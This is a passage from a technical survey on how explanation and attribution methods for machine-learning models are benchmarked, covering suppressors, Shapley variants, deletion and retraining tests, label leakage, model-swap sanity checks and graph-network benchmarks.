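$$D_1 = 2\alpha - \alpha^2 + \alpha^2 s_1^2(2c^2 - 1), \qquad D_2 = \alpha^2 c^2 s_1^2.$$

Permutation importance shuffles a feature's values instead, which gives

$$P_1 = 2\alpha + 2\alpha^2 c^2 s_1^2, \qquad P_2 = 2\alpha^2 c^2 s_1^2.$$

The table shows the values of these formulas for $s_1^2 = 0.8$, $s_2^2 = 0.5$ and $c = 0.8$. The accuracy row shows how many percentage points of accuracy the classifier loses without each feature.

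| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Share of $x_2$, by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.70 | −0.71 | 50% |
| Increase in error when the weight is set to zero | 1.02 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Permutation importance | 1.91 | 0.51 | 21% |
| Loss of accuracy | 47 | 10 | 18% |
| Covariance with the label | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Wilming and colleagues read the table as evidence against faithfulness scores. By construction, $x_2$ is independent of the label, but deletion and permutation assign it a fifth of the total. An attribution method that highlights $x_2$ will therefore look correct to anyone who checks it with these scores.

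A defender of faithfulness can point out that, in the same table, losing $x_2$ lowers the classifier's accuracy by 10 percentage points. They would conclude that the classifier relies on $x_2$ and that the covariance map is wrong to give it zero attribution. Both sides accept the numbers but disagree about what "important" should mean.

Both positions are harder to defend when the data change but the classifier does not. Suppose a hospital applies the same weights to data in which the noise in the two features is uncorrelated. Subtracting $x_2$ now only adds noise. Setting its weight to zero *reduces* the squared error by 0.25 and raises accuracy from 81% to 87%, while shuffling $x_2$ has no effect on average. The deletion score has fallen from 0.25 to −0.25 and the permutation score from 0.51 to zero, though the model is the same. This supports Haufe and colleagues' view that nobody can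 interpret a model's weights without knowing the distribution of the data, and it means that scores based on prediction error never describe the model alone. But the label covariance map is (1, 0) on both datasets, so it doesn't show that $x_2$ helps the classifier on the first and hurts it on the second.

### Two versions of the Shapley value

This debate takes its slogan from *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), which compares two ways of computing Shapley values. Both require the model's average output when only some features are known. The *interventional* version fills in the missing features without regard to the known ones, which breaks the correlations between the two groups. The *observational* version averages only over inputs that match the known features, which preserves those correlations.

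For a linear model, each feature's interventional value is its weight times its distance from the average, as in the loan example. The observational version shares credit among correlated features. Chen and colleagues use the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ and the input (1, 1, 1), with normally distributed features of mean 0 and variance 1. If the features are independent, both versions give (1, 2, 3). If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.8, the observational values become (1, 2.4, 2.6).

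Chen and colleagues call the interventional version "true to the model" and the observational version "true to the data". They use "the data" to mean the correlations between features, whereas the statistical association property concerns each feature's relation to the label. This difference matters in the two-channel example, where a signal of 1 and a disturbance of 1 give the input (2, 1).

| Map | Model $x_1 - x_2$ | Model that reads only $x_1$ |
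|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley values | (2, −1) | (2, 0) |
| Observational Shapley values | (0.73, 0.27) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| Label covariance map | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The observational version assigns importance to the suppressor, $x_2$, in both columns. In the second column, $x_2$ is unrelated to the label and does not affect the output, so neither side of the debate has a reason to highlight it. It receives an importance of 0.5 only because it correlates with $x_1$.

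Chen and colleagues see a use for such scores. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using a US health survey of 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional value was zero, but it still had a nonzero observational value. An auditor could likewise use observational values to discover that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers left out. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis can reveal this too.

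They argue that the right version depends on the application, and they support this with two experiments. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan default, ranked each applicant's features by each version of Shapley value, and set up to ten features to their averages in that order. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. This was guaranteed, because setting a feature to its average changes a linear model's score by exactly that feature's interventional value. The experiment illustrates well what interventional values mean, but it doesn't show whether an applicant who made these changes would be more likely to repay.

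The second experiment used real gene activity from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response. The response was the summed activity of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. Chen and colleagues fitted a lasso, a linear model whose penalty sets many weights to zero, and ranked the genes by average importance. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one. When they switched to an elastic net, whose penalty spreads weight over correlated genes, interventional values worked about as well. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the observational values took six hours.

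Both rankings beat a random order, the only model-free baseline in the comparison. Ranking the genes by their covariance with the response would have been a more demanding test and would have exposed another ambiguity in "true to the data". A gene that merely correlates with one of the 40 is associated with the response, so a method can highlight it without violating the statistical association property. Under Chen and colleagues' ground truth, however, highlighting it is an error because the gene is not a cause.

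Chen and colleagues hoped that rewriting a model in terms of independent factors would remove the conflict. The whitening transforms that Clark and colleagues tested are a step toward such factors, but in the two-channel example they make weights and covariances agree by mixing signal into the suppressor. The choice between the two versions was still open in 2026, when *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* called it a source of controversy and computed both for a fairness audit on US census data.

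### Deletion and insertion scores

A faithfulness score seems a natural way to judge an explanation that is meant to describe the model. The most common scores are *deletion* and *insertion*. Deletion replaces the pixels of an image in order of importance and measures how fast the model's output falls. Insertion starts from an empty image and adds the most important pixels first. Both need a value for the missing pixels.

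The choice of replacement value can decide which method scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024), which uses "baseline" in its title to mean the replacement value, proves this for linear models. Suppose one pixel has a weight of 1 and a value of 0.9, and another has a weight of 2 and a value of 0.1. Replacing them with zero changes the output by 0.9 and 0.2, so the first pixel matters more. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by 0.5 and 1 on average, so the second matters more. Methods such as Integrated Gradients and the gradient times the input therefore get the best possible deletion scores when pixels are replaced with zeros, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad get them when noise is added.

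Picard and colleagues found the same instability in a large image classifier. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and the ranking changed considerably with the choice of replacement values. The insertion ranking was much more stable, but this is because insertion favours maps that quickly make the picture look normal again. About 80% of the insertion score accumulates while the picture is still mostly replacement values and unlike anything the network saw in training.

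Picard and colleagues found that none of the existing replacements they tested both removed the information and kept the picture realistic. With most of them, the network confidently predicted a class even when replacement values filled the whole picture. They propose generating, for each network, a replacement that leaves its last hidden layer at zero, which improves the trade-off.

Even a perfect replacement would not make deletion scores agree with the data-centred standard. In the two-channel example, no classifier can exceed 69% without $x_2$, so any procedure that deprives the model of $x_2$ will give it a high importance score.

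### Retraining moves the test towards the data

In the ROAR ("remove and retrain") test, Hooker and colleagues trained new networks on the altered pictures, and several established methods did no better than random numbers or an edge filter. Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar pictures, but it also changes what the test measures, as their own check on artificial data shows.

Their data have 16 features:

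$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{10},$$

where the label is the sign of $z$, $\eta$ is a disturbance and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The signal pattern $a$ is non-zero for only four features, while the disturbance reaches all 16 and is roughly ten times as strong as the signal. The other 12 features are therefore suppressors. Hooker and colleagues regarded a ranking that puts these 12 first as the worst possible one.

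Without retraining, removing features in this order quickly ruined a least-squares model's accuracy, which Hooker and colleagues counted as a failure of the test. With retraining, accuracy held up until 75% of the features had been removed and only the informative ones were left to remove. By the model-centred standard, however, the result without retraining was right, because the original model did rely on the 12 features to cancel the disturbance. A retrained model does not need them because it can cancel the disturbance by comparing the four informative features with one another. Hooker and colleagues thus validated their test against a data-centred ground truth.

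A proof in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) leads to the same conclusion. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent coin flips and let the label be $x_1$. An attribution method marks one of the two features, depending on the model. When it marks $x_2$, the test removes $x_2$ and the label can still be read from $x_1$. Suppose we alter every map so that $x_1$ gets the sum of the two scores and $x_2$ gets slightly less. The altered map always marks $x_1$, contains no information about the model, and gets the best possible ROAR score. It ranks the features in the same order as the label covariance map.

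Song and colleagues then looked for the same effect in photographs by blurring attribution maps with a filter that has no access to the model or the picture. The ROAR score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring helps because the removed pixels then form connected patches, and removing patches destroys more of the picture than removing scattered pixels. When random maps were used to remove half of each bird photograph, retrained networks still reached 71% accuracy if the missing pixels were scattered, but only 28% if they formed a single rectangle. Hooker and colleagues' random control scattered its pixels, so it was easier to beat than a random rectangle would have been.

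### Label leakage

Many attribution methods produce a separate map for each class, which gives them another way to score well without describing the model. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that a map made for the true class can reveal the label by hiding the evidence against that class.

Suppose two independent clues each point to the correct one of two equally likely classes 80% of the time. Someone who sees both clues is right 80% of the time, since the clues cancel out when they disagree. Now suppose a map for the true class highlights one clue, and picks one that supports that class whenever possible. Someone who follows the highlighted clue is right 96% of the time. The highlighted clue predicts the label better than both clues together because it was chosen using the true class.

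Jethani and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hospital note that says a patient "denies chest pain". If the map leaves out "denies", a patient with a 55% chance of readmission might appear to have an 80% chance. Using the predicted class instead of the true one stops the true label from leaking on average, but the prediction can still look more certain than it is.

A retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels to predict the class. If a method always highlights the left edge for cats and the right edge for dogs, the network can tell them apart by where pixels are missing. This raises the method's score in a test that keeps the highlighted pixels. In ROAR, which removes them, it lowers the score because accuracy doesn't drop.

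The label covariance map uses labels too, but with two classes it is the same for every input, so it cannot reveal any particular input's label. If there is a separate covariance map for each class and the evaluator uses the input's true label to choose between them, the chosen map can reveal that label.

### Which question calls for which standard

Haufe and colleagues accept that an explanation can be correct in several senses, and that no single map can serve a regulator, a doctor and a developer at once. The table lists four questions that people commonly try to answer with an explanation map.

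| Question | Who might ask | What a correct answer depends on | Should it include a suppressor? | Is the label covariance map suitable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which features carry information about the label? | A scientist looking for signs of a disease | The data | No | Yes, if each informative feature covaries with the label |
| Which inputs affect the model's output? | An engineer worried about a loose electrode | The model, and the inputs it will meet | Yes | No |
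| What would change the model's decision? | A declined loan applicant | The model, and which changes are possible | Sometimes | No |
| What would change the outcome itself? | A doctor choosing a treatment | Causes and effects in the world | No, if it has no effect on the outcome | No, it shows only associations |

People easily confuse the last two questions. For the classifier with weights 0.70 and −0.71, take the input (1, 0). The smallest change that brings it to the decision boundary lowers $x_1$ by 0.49 and raises $x_2$, the suppressor, by 0.50. Making this change would alter the decision but not the label. Changing $x_1$ alone would not alter the label either, because in this example the label influences $x_1$, not the reverse. A doctor who treats a symptom because it ranks high on a covariance map makes the same mistake as one who treats a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues cite a result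 that finding effective interventions generally requires complete knowledge of the causal structure, which people rarely have.

Computing both kinds of map and comparing them helps with the first two questions. In the two-feature problem, $x_2$ would seem irrelevant from its covariance of 0 alone and predictive of the label from its deletion score of 0.25 alone. Together, the two values suggest that $x_2$ is a suppressor, but they do not prove it, since a gene that acts only in combination with another can also have zero covariance with a disease and a high deletion score.

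## Tests that change the model while the data stay fixed

A map that ignores the model, such as a label covariance map or an edge filter's output, cannot change when someone replaces the model but keeps the data. A researcher can detect such maps by applying an attribution method to two models that use different features of the same data. If the method describes the model, the two maps should differ in a way the researcher knows in advance.

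### Two models and ten features

Suppose a dataset has ten features, each with variance 1. Features 1 and 2 both equal the label, which is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the other eight are independent noise. Model A outputs feature 1 and model B outputs feature 2, so both are always right. The ground truth for each model is now the one feature it uses.

With unlimited data, the label covariance map gives features 1 and 2 a score of 1 each and the rest zero. Half of its importance falls on the right feature whichever model is running, so its mass accuracy is 0.5, against 0.1 for random numbers. To measure how far a map moves when B replaces A, divide each map's absolute scores by their total and compare:

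$$D = \tfrac12 \sum_j \big|s_j^{A} - s_j^{B}\big|.$$

$D$ is 0 if the two maps are identical and 1 if they have no feature in common.

| Map | Mass accuracy, model A | Mass accuracy, model B | Movement $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Label covariance map | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Activation pattern | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Random numbers, drawn again for each model | 0.1 on average | 0.1 on average | about 0.3 |
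| Exact weights with the first two entries exchanged | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On a benchmark with only one of these models, the label covariance map would score five times better than chance. Swapping the models shows that none of this advantage comes from the model. The zero is exact at any sample size, because the map comes from the same table both times.

A fixed map's mass accuracy, averaged over the two models, is at most 0.5. If the map puts a share $p_1$ of its importance on feature 1 and $p_2$ on feature 2, its average is $(p_1 + p_2)/2$, and the shares sum to at most 1. With $K$ identical features and a model for each, the maximum is $1/K$. A benchmark designer can therefore increase $K$ to make the task as hard as they like for maps that ignore the model, without making it harder for an exact explanation.

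The activation pattern fails this test because it depends on the model only through the outputs, which are the same for A and B. Observational Shapley values fail for the same reason. A method can therefore show zero movement without ignoring the model, because it may be unable to distinguish models that agree on all the data.

Adding noise to the copies distinguishes the two possibilities. Let features 1 and 2 each be the label plus independent noise of variance 1. On these two features, the activation pattern is (2, 1) for model A and (1, 2) for model B, so it changes by 1/3 between the models and has a mass accuracy of 2/3. The label covariance map remains (1, 1) for both models.

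### Networks built by hand

*XAI-Units* tests attribution methods on small networks whose weights are set by hand, so the features each network uses are known. Each network isolates one kind of behaviour, such as a weighted sum, a logical OR, or one feature cancelling another, and comes with a generator of synthetic data on which it makes no errors. The expected attribution of a feature is usually the change in output when a reference value, mostly zero, replaces the feature's value. The benchmark reports the mean squared error between a method's attributions and the expected ones, and repeats the test on a trained network.

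Nearly every method had an error of zero on the weighted sum, but their errors differed in other cases. One network's output depends on a feature being zero, as a diagnosis might depend on a heart rate of zero. InputXGradient assigns that feature zero attribution because the input is zero, and its error was 11.9, compared with zero for Integrated Gradients.

Knowing exactly what the attributions should be also helps researchers find bugs. In one network, some features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they cannot affect the predicted probabilities. DeepLift, as implemented in the widely used Captum library, still gave them a lot of importance, with an average error of 62.9. The library applied a normalisation step to the probabilities, but the original method applies it to the scores before they are converted into probabilities. Correcting this reduced the error to zero.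 If the network had been trained and its mechanism unknown, a researcher might have attributed the error to the network instead of the library.

These results may not carry over fully to trained networks. When features cancelled each other, three gradient-based methods had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built network but only 0.06 to 0.11 on the trained one, although the expected answer is certain only for the hand-built network. *XAI-Units* plausibly attributes the gap to how the two networks represent cancellation. The hand-built network forces the gradients of its hidden neurons to zero whenever a cancellation occurs, whereas training probably spreads the behaviour over many neurons. A method can therefore do badly because of how the test network was built. *AttributionLab*, whose tests are also fully synthetic, acknowledges that its settings may look primitive beside networks trained on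 real data, but defends them as a laboratory for checking methods before deployment.

The text test in *XAI-Units* is closer to practice. It uses two versions of a small language model, both fine-tuned to give a fixed response whenever the prompt contains a trigger word. The scores below measure how much of the attribution falls on the trigger.

| Method | Version that responds more reliably | Other version |
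|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation (removes one word at a time) | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.04 | −0.01 |

The ranking is reassuringly the same in both columns, but the scores are much lower for the less reliable version. Once training is involved, it is again unclear whether low scores come from the method or the model.

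In *XAI-Units*, each hand-built network fits its own dataset perfectly, so the data and the model follow the same rule. If that rule is a weighted sum of independent features with equal variance, each feature's covariance with the label is proportional to its weight. Multiplying that covariance by the feature's value then gives the expected attribution, up to a constant, without using the network. Adding duplicate features and building several networks that read different copies would be an easy way to remove this shortcut.

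### Networks steered towards a known feature

Researchers can choose what a large image classifier has to learn, even though they cannot set its weights by hand. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, into photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every class of object appears in every kind of scene, and there are 100,000 pictures in total. They trained one network on these pictures to name the object and another to name the scene.

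They then checked what the networks had learned. Without the objects, the object network fell to about 10% accuracy, which is chance, while the scene network lost nothing. With grey in place of the scenes, the result was the other way round. A good attribution method should therefore give the pasted object much more importance in the object network. Yang and Kim call the difference the *model contrast score*:

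$$\mathrm{MCS} = G(f_{\text{object}}) - G(f_{\text{scene}}),$$

where $G$ is the average importance of the object's pixels over all correctly classified pictures, with each map scaled to run from 0 to 1. Because it is a difference, a map of zeros gains nothing from giving the object little importance in the scene network.

Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer, scored highest among the methods that return a map. TCAV, which measures a model's sensitivity to a concept such as "dog" and returns no map, scored slightly higher.

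In a second series, Yang and Kim trained ten networks to classify scenes. They pasted a dog into every picture of one scene class for the first network, two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten. A dog that appears only in bamboo forests identifies the class, but it becomes useless for classification once it appears in every class. The importance that Grad-CAM gave to the dog fell as the dog became more common. Guided Backprop's output hardly changed, and the dog's edges stayed visible.

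The networks changed less smoothly than the design suggests. Removing the dog from images of bamboo forests lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points when dogs appeared in up to six classes, but by almost nothing when they appeared in seven or more. A correct map would probably show a similar drop in the dog's importance between six and seven classes. Yang and Kim account for this by correlating each method's scores with the measured loss of accuracy, which is a better reference than the number of classes.

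A network that loses 19 points without the dog evidently didn't rely on the scene alone. This also answers much of the objection from Zhou and colleagues that a network could always do so, even if the dog predicts the label perfectly. The objection is stronger against benchmarks that don't test for such a drop.

Zhou and colleagues also tested their design, with random labels and planted alterations, on beer reviews and got worse results than on pictures. They changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive, and to "a" in those labelled negative. A network with an attention mechanism, which weights each word when summarising the text, classified over 97% of the reviews correctly. It must have used the articles, yet they received 8.6% of the attention in the first run, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

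In another version, the articles in one half of the review depended on the label, while those in the other half were all "a" or all "the" at random. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention on average over 11 networks, and the uninformative ones received about 12.6%. Attention was concentrated on articles in general, but no more on the informative ones than on the others. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before explaining the real model, which means training a model that is certain to use a known feature and checking that the method finds it.

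Planting a known feature in the data tests whether a method can find that feature, but not whether the method needed the model, because changing the data affects the label covariance map as well as the network. If a watermark is always in the same corner and appears only on positive pictures, the covariance map marks that corner and little else. Yang and Kim's comparison keeps the pictures fixed but changes the labels, so a covariance map computed from the new labels would change too, although it would not reliably follow the object, since the objects are in random positions.

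One could keep both the pictures and the labels fixed by building the difference into the networks. To do this, one could assign labels at random and put a watermark in both the top left and top right corners of every positive picture. One network would have a fixed first layer that blanks the left corner, and the other would have one that blanks the right corner. Both networks can reach full accuracy, but each can use only one watermark, while the label covariance map marks both watermarks. This is the ten-feature example with trained networks. The test would be easy for gradient methods because the gradient at a blanked pixel is exactly zero, so failing it would be more informative than passing.

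### Random weights and random labels

The oldest widely used test of this kind needs no special data. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the attribution maps before and after. In a separate test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

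The gradient and Grad-CAM changed clearly in both tests. Guided Backprop and its combination with Grad-CAM stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were random. For Integrated Gradients and InputXGradient, the result depended on the measure. The rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but it stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues compared absolute values. The signs had changed but the outline of the bird remained, so a user looking at an ordinary heat map of absolute values would miss the difference.

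The label covariance map fails the first test because randomizing the model's weights does not change it. It passes the second because shuffling the labels reduces every covariance to random error, which changes the map completely. Passing the label test shows that a map depends on the relation between features and labels, as Adebayo and colleagues intended, but a map can depend on that relation without depending on the model. The table compares the designs on this point, assuming the researcher recomputes the covariance map whenever the data change.

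| Design | What changes | Does an edge filter's map change? | Does a label covariance map change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models that read different copies of a feature | Model | No | No |
| Random weights | Model | No | No |
| Shuffled labels | Labels and model | No | Yes |
| Object labels or scene labels | Labels and model | No | Yes |
| Random labels with a planted watermark | Pictures, labels and model | Yes, where the watermark is | Yes |

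Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a method may describe a trained network and a random one correctly even if its maps for the two look alike. If the pictures are of handwritten digits, for example, a map for the trained network ought to highlight the digit, and the random network may respond to it too because the picture contains nothing else. In their terms, the task is a confounder, since it determines both what the trained network learns and which pictures the researcher uses for the comparison.

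They therefore designed tasks in which the right answers differ. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit and trained two networks on the same pictures, one to identify the addition and one to identify the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. The gradient and Guided Backprop each highlighted the object the network needed, and the maps looked different from those of a random network. In another task, each picture combined two photographs, only one of which determined the label. Both methods again highlighted mainly the relevant half.

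The evidence on whether Guided Backprop is sensitive to the model is mixed. Yona and Greenfeld show a small number of example maps, whereas Yang and Kim averaged over 10,000 photographs and found little change. Two separate objects on a black background are probably also easier to tell apart than a dog and the forest behind it. Guided Backprop seems to respond to large differences between networks in simple pictures and to keep showing edges in complicated ones. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more broadly that if a careful version of the test lets both methods pass, the test is too weak to help anyone choose between them.

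Replacing the trained weights with random ones is a crude test. A random network is useless at the task, and nobody knows what its correct map would look like, so the test can show only whether the map changed. If the replacement is instead another competent model, and the features it relies on are known, the researcher can also check whether the map changed correctly.

### Graph networks that ignore the planted pattern

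Two models can differ even when nobody intended them to. The best-documented cases involve graph neural networks, which classify molecules, social networks and other structures made of nodes and links. Many of their benchmarks add a small pattern to a random graph, such as five nodes in the shape of a house, and treat that pattern as the ground truth.

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, warned that a network may solve such a task without using the planted pattern. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises their objections. If one class contains pattern A and the other pattern B, a network can output the first class by default and switch only when it detects B. It then never uses A, so a faithful explanation could not highlight it. A network may also need only part of a pattern. A trivial rule, such as marking a node's nearest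 neighbours, can also match the ground truth without using the network.

The last problem is that, like the label covariance map, a graph baseline can score well while ignoring the model. In *GraphFramEx*, Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022) tested PageRank, which scores nodes from the links alone, and found that simple baselines of this kind almost always beat the specialised explanation methods on the early synthetic datasets.

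In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) came across a case where the model really did change while the data stayed fixed. They trained three types of graph network on four synthetic tasks, and the best network of each type was 100% accurate. In one task, every graph contains either a house or a ring of five nodes. A house has one more link than a ring, which raises the average number of links per node from 2.00 to 2.08. A network can therefore ignore the shapes and in effect count links. Fontanesi and colleagues made a second ground truth for this rule, consisting of all nodes with more than three links.

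The table shows the AUROC of two attribution methods against both ground truths. CAM divides a graph network's output into one contribution per node.

| Network | Integrated Gradients, planted shape | Integrated Gradients, link count | CAM, planted shape | CAM, link count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph echo state network | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Graph isomorphism network | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
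| Graph convolution | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Integrated Gradients would appear to work well on the isomorphism network and poorly on the echo state network if it were judged only by the planted shape. With the second ground truth, it scores better on the echo state network than on the isomorphism network. Most likely, the two networks use different rules and the method describes each fairly well.

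The evidence is circular, however, because Fontanesi and colleagues infer the rule from the same maps it is supposed to check. They conclude that the convolutional networks, which include the last two in the table, rely more on the planted shape, but on this task both methods fit the graph convolution better with link counts. An intervention that adds one link to the random part of a graph containing a ring, raising the average to 2.08, would settle this by showing whether the network then predicts "house". The second ground truth also needs its own baseline, since ranking nodes by number of links gets a perfect AUROC for all three networks.

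Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson (2025), in *A True-to-the-model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers*, avoid the guesswork by fixing a graph network's weights in advance. In its simplest form, the network gives each node the majority label among its neighbours. The authors call a set of links important if removing the whole set makes the predicted class lose its majority, but removing any smaller part does not. The ground truth consists of every link in at least one such set.

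This definition deals with redundant evidence. Suppose a node has three neighbours with label 1 and one with label 0. Removing one link to a label-1 neighbour still leaves a two-to-one majority, so no single removal changes the decision. Removing any two of these links produces a tie. All three therefore count as important, and the link to the label-0 neighbour does not. None of the explanation methods that Nerini and colleagues tested always ranked the important links first. The methods often marked more distant links whose information never reached the node, and some of the methods were numerically unstable.

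### A map can move and still be wrong

Sensitivity to the model is necessary for model-centred correctness, provided that the models really use different features, but it is not sufficient. The last row of the ten-feature table, where the first two weights are swapped, changes as much between models as an exact account does, yet it is wrong about both models. Similarly, a program that seeded a random number generator with a network's weights would give each network its own reproducible map and easily pass the random-weights test.

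Published work sometimes treats weight randomisation as a sufficient test of an explanation. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises the weights of a new image classifier, finds that its explanation maps change, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. The test supports only the weaker claim that the highlighted regions depend on the weights.

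An attribution map can also change too much when the model changes. Nerini and colleagues note that multiplying their network's weights by a constant leaves every classification unchanged, yet they had to rescale the weights to get stable maps from some methods. In a network with rectifiers, doubling a hidden neuron's incoming weights and constant term while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output identical for every input. A map that changes in response reflects the particular weights used to express the function, rather than the function itself. A good set of tests would include such a pair of networks and check that the map stays the same.

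Networks designed to explain themselves need this scrutiny too. Some graph networks select part of the graph, which serves as the explanation, and then classify the graph from that part. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* shows that, despite this design, many of these networks can reach the best possible accuracy with selections that are unrelated to how they infer the label, and that most faithfulness scores can miss the problem.

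### What a benchmark report should contain

Readers of a benchmark need to know which kind of correctness its scores measure and how much of each score an attribution map could get without using the trained model.

1. **Where the ground truth comes from.** It may come from the rule behind the labels, from human annotation, or from the model. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) provides 50,000 small molecules and seven tasks, with a ground truth based on the reasons for the labels. Tortorella (2025) finds that the usual generated graphs are too easy and proposes deriving the ground truth from real classification tasks instead. Harder and more realistic data are welcome, but a trained network may still use something else. If the report claims that a ground truth describes the model, it should include the evidence, such as the loss of accuracy when the feature is missing.

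2. **Scores for maps that ignore the model.** These should include random numbers, a filter that uses only the input, and the label covariance map, all under the same metric as the attribution methods. For graphs, PageRank or the number of links can take the place of the image filter. The report should state which examples the covariance map comes from and how the researchers coded the labels. If the task is nonlinear, they should add a model-free map that can detect the relevant pattern, such as the covariance of the squared features.

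3. **At least one model swap on fixed data.** The two models should have similar accuracy and rely on different features, and the researchers should confirm this by intervening on the inputs. The report should give the score for each model as well as the movement between the two maps. Methods that involve random sampling, such as LIME, also need a second run on the same model, because some of their movement is noise.

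Existing benchmarks tend to have only some of these items. GECOBench does not independently establish which words each version of BERT uses, the watermark experiments on cats and dogs have no covariance map, and *XAI-Units* reports no model-free maps for its tabular, image or text tests.
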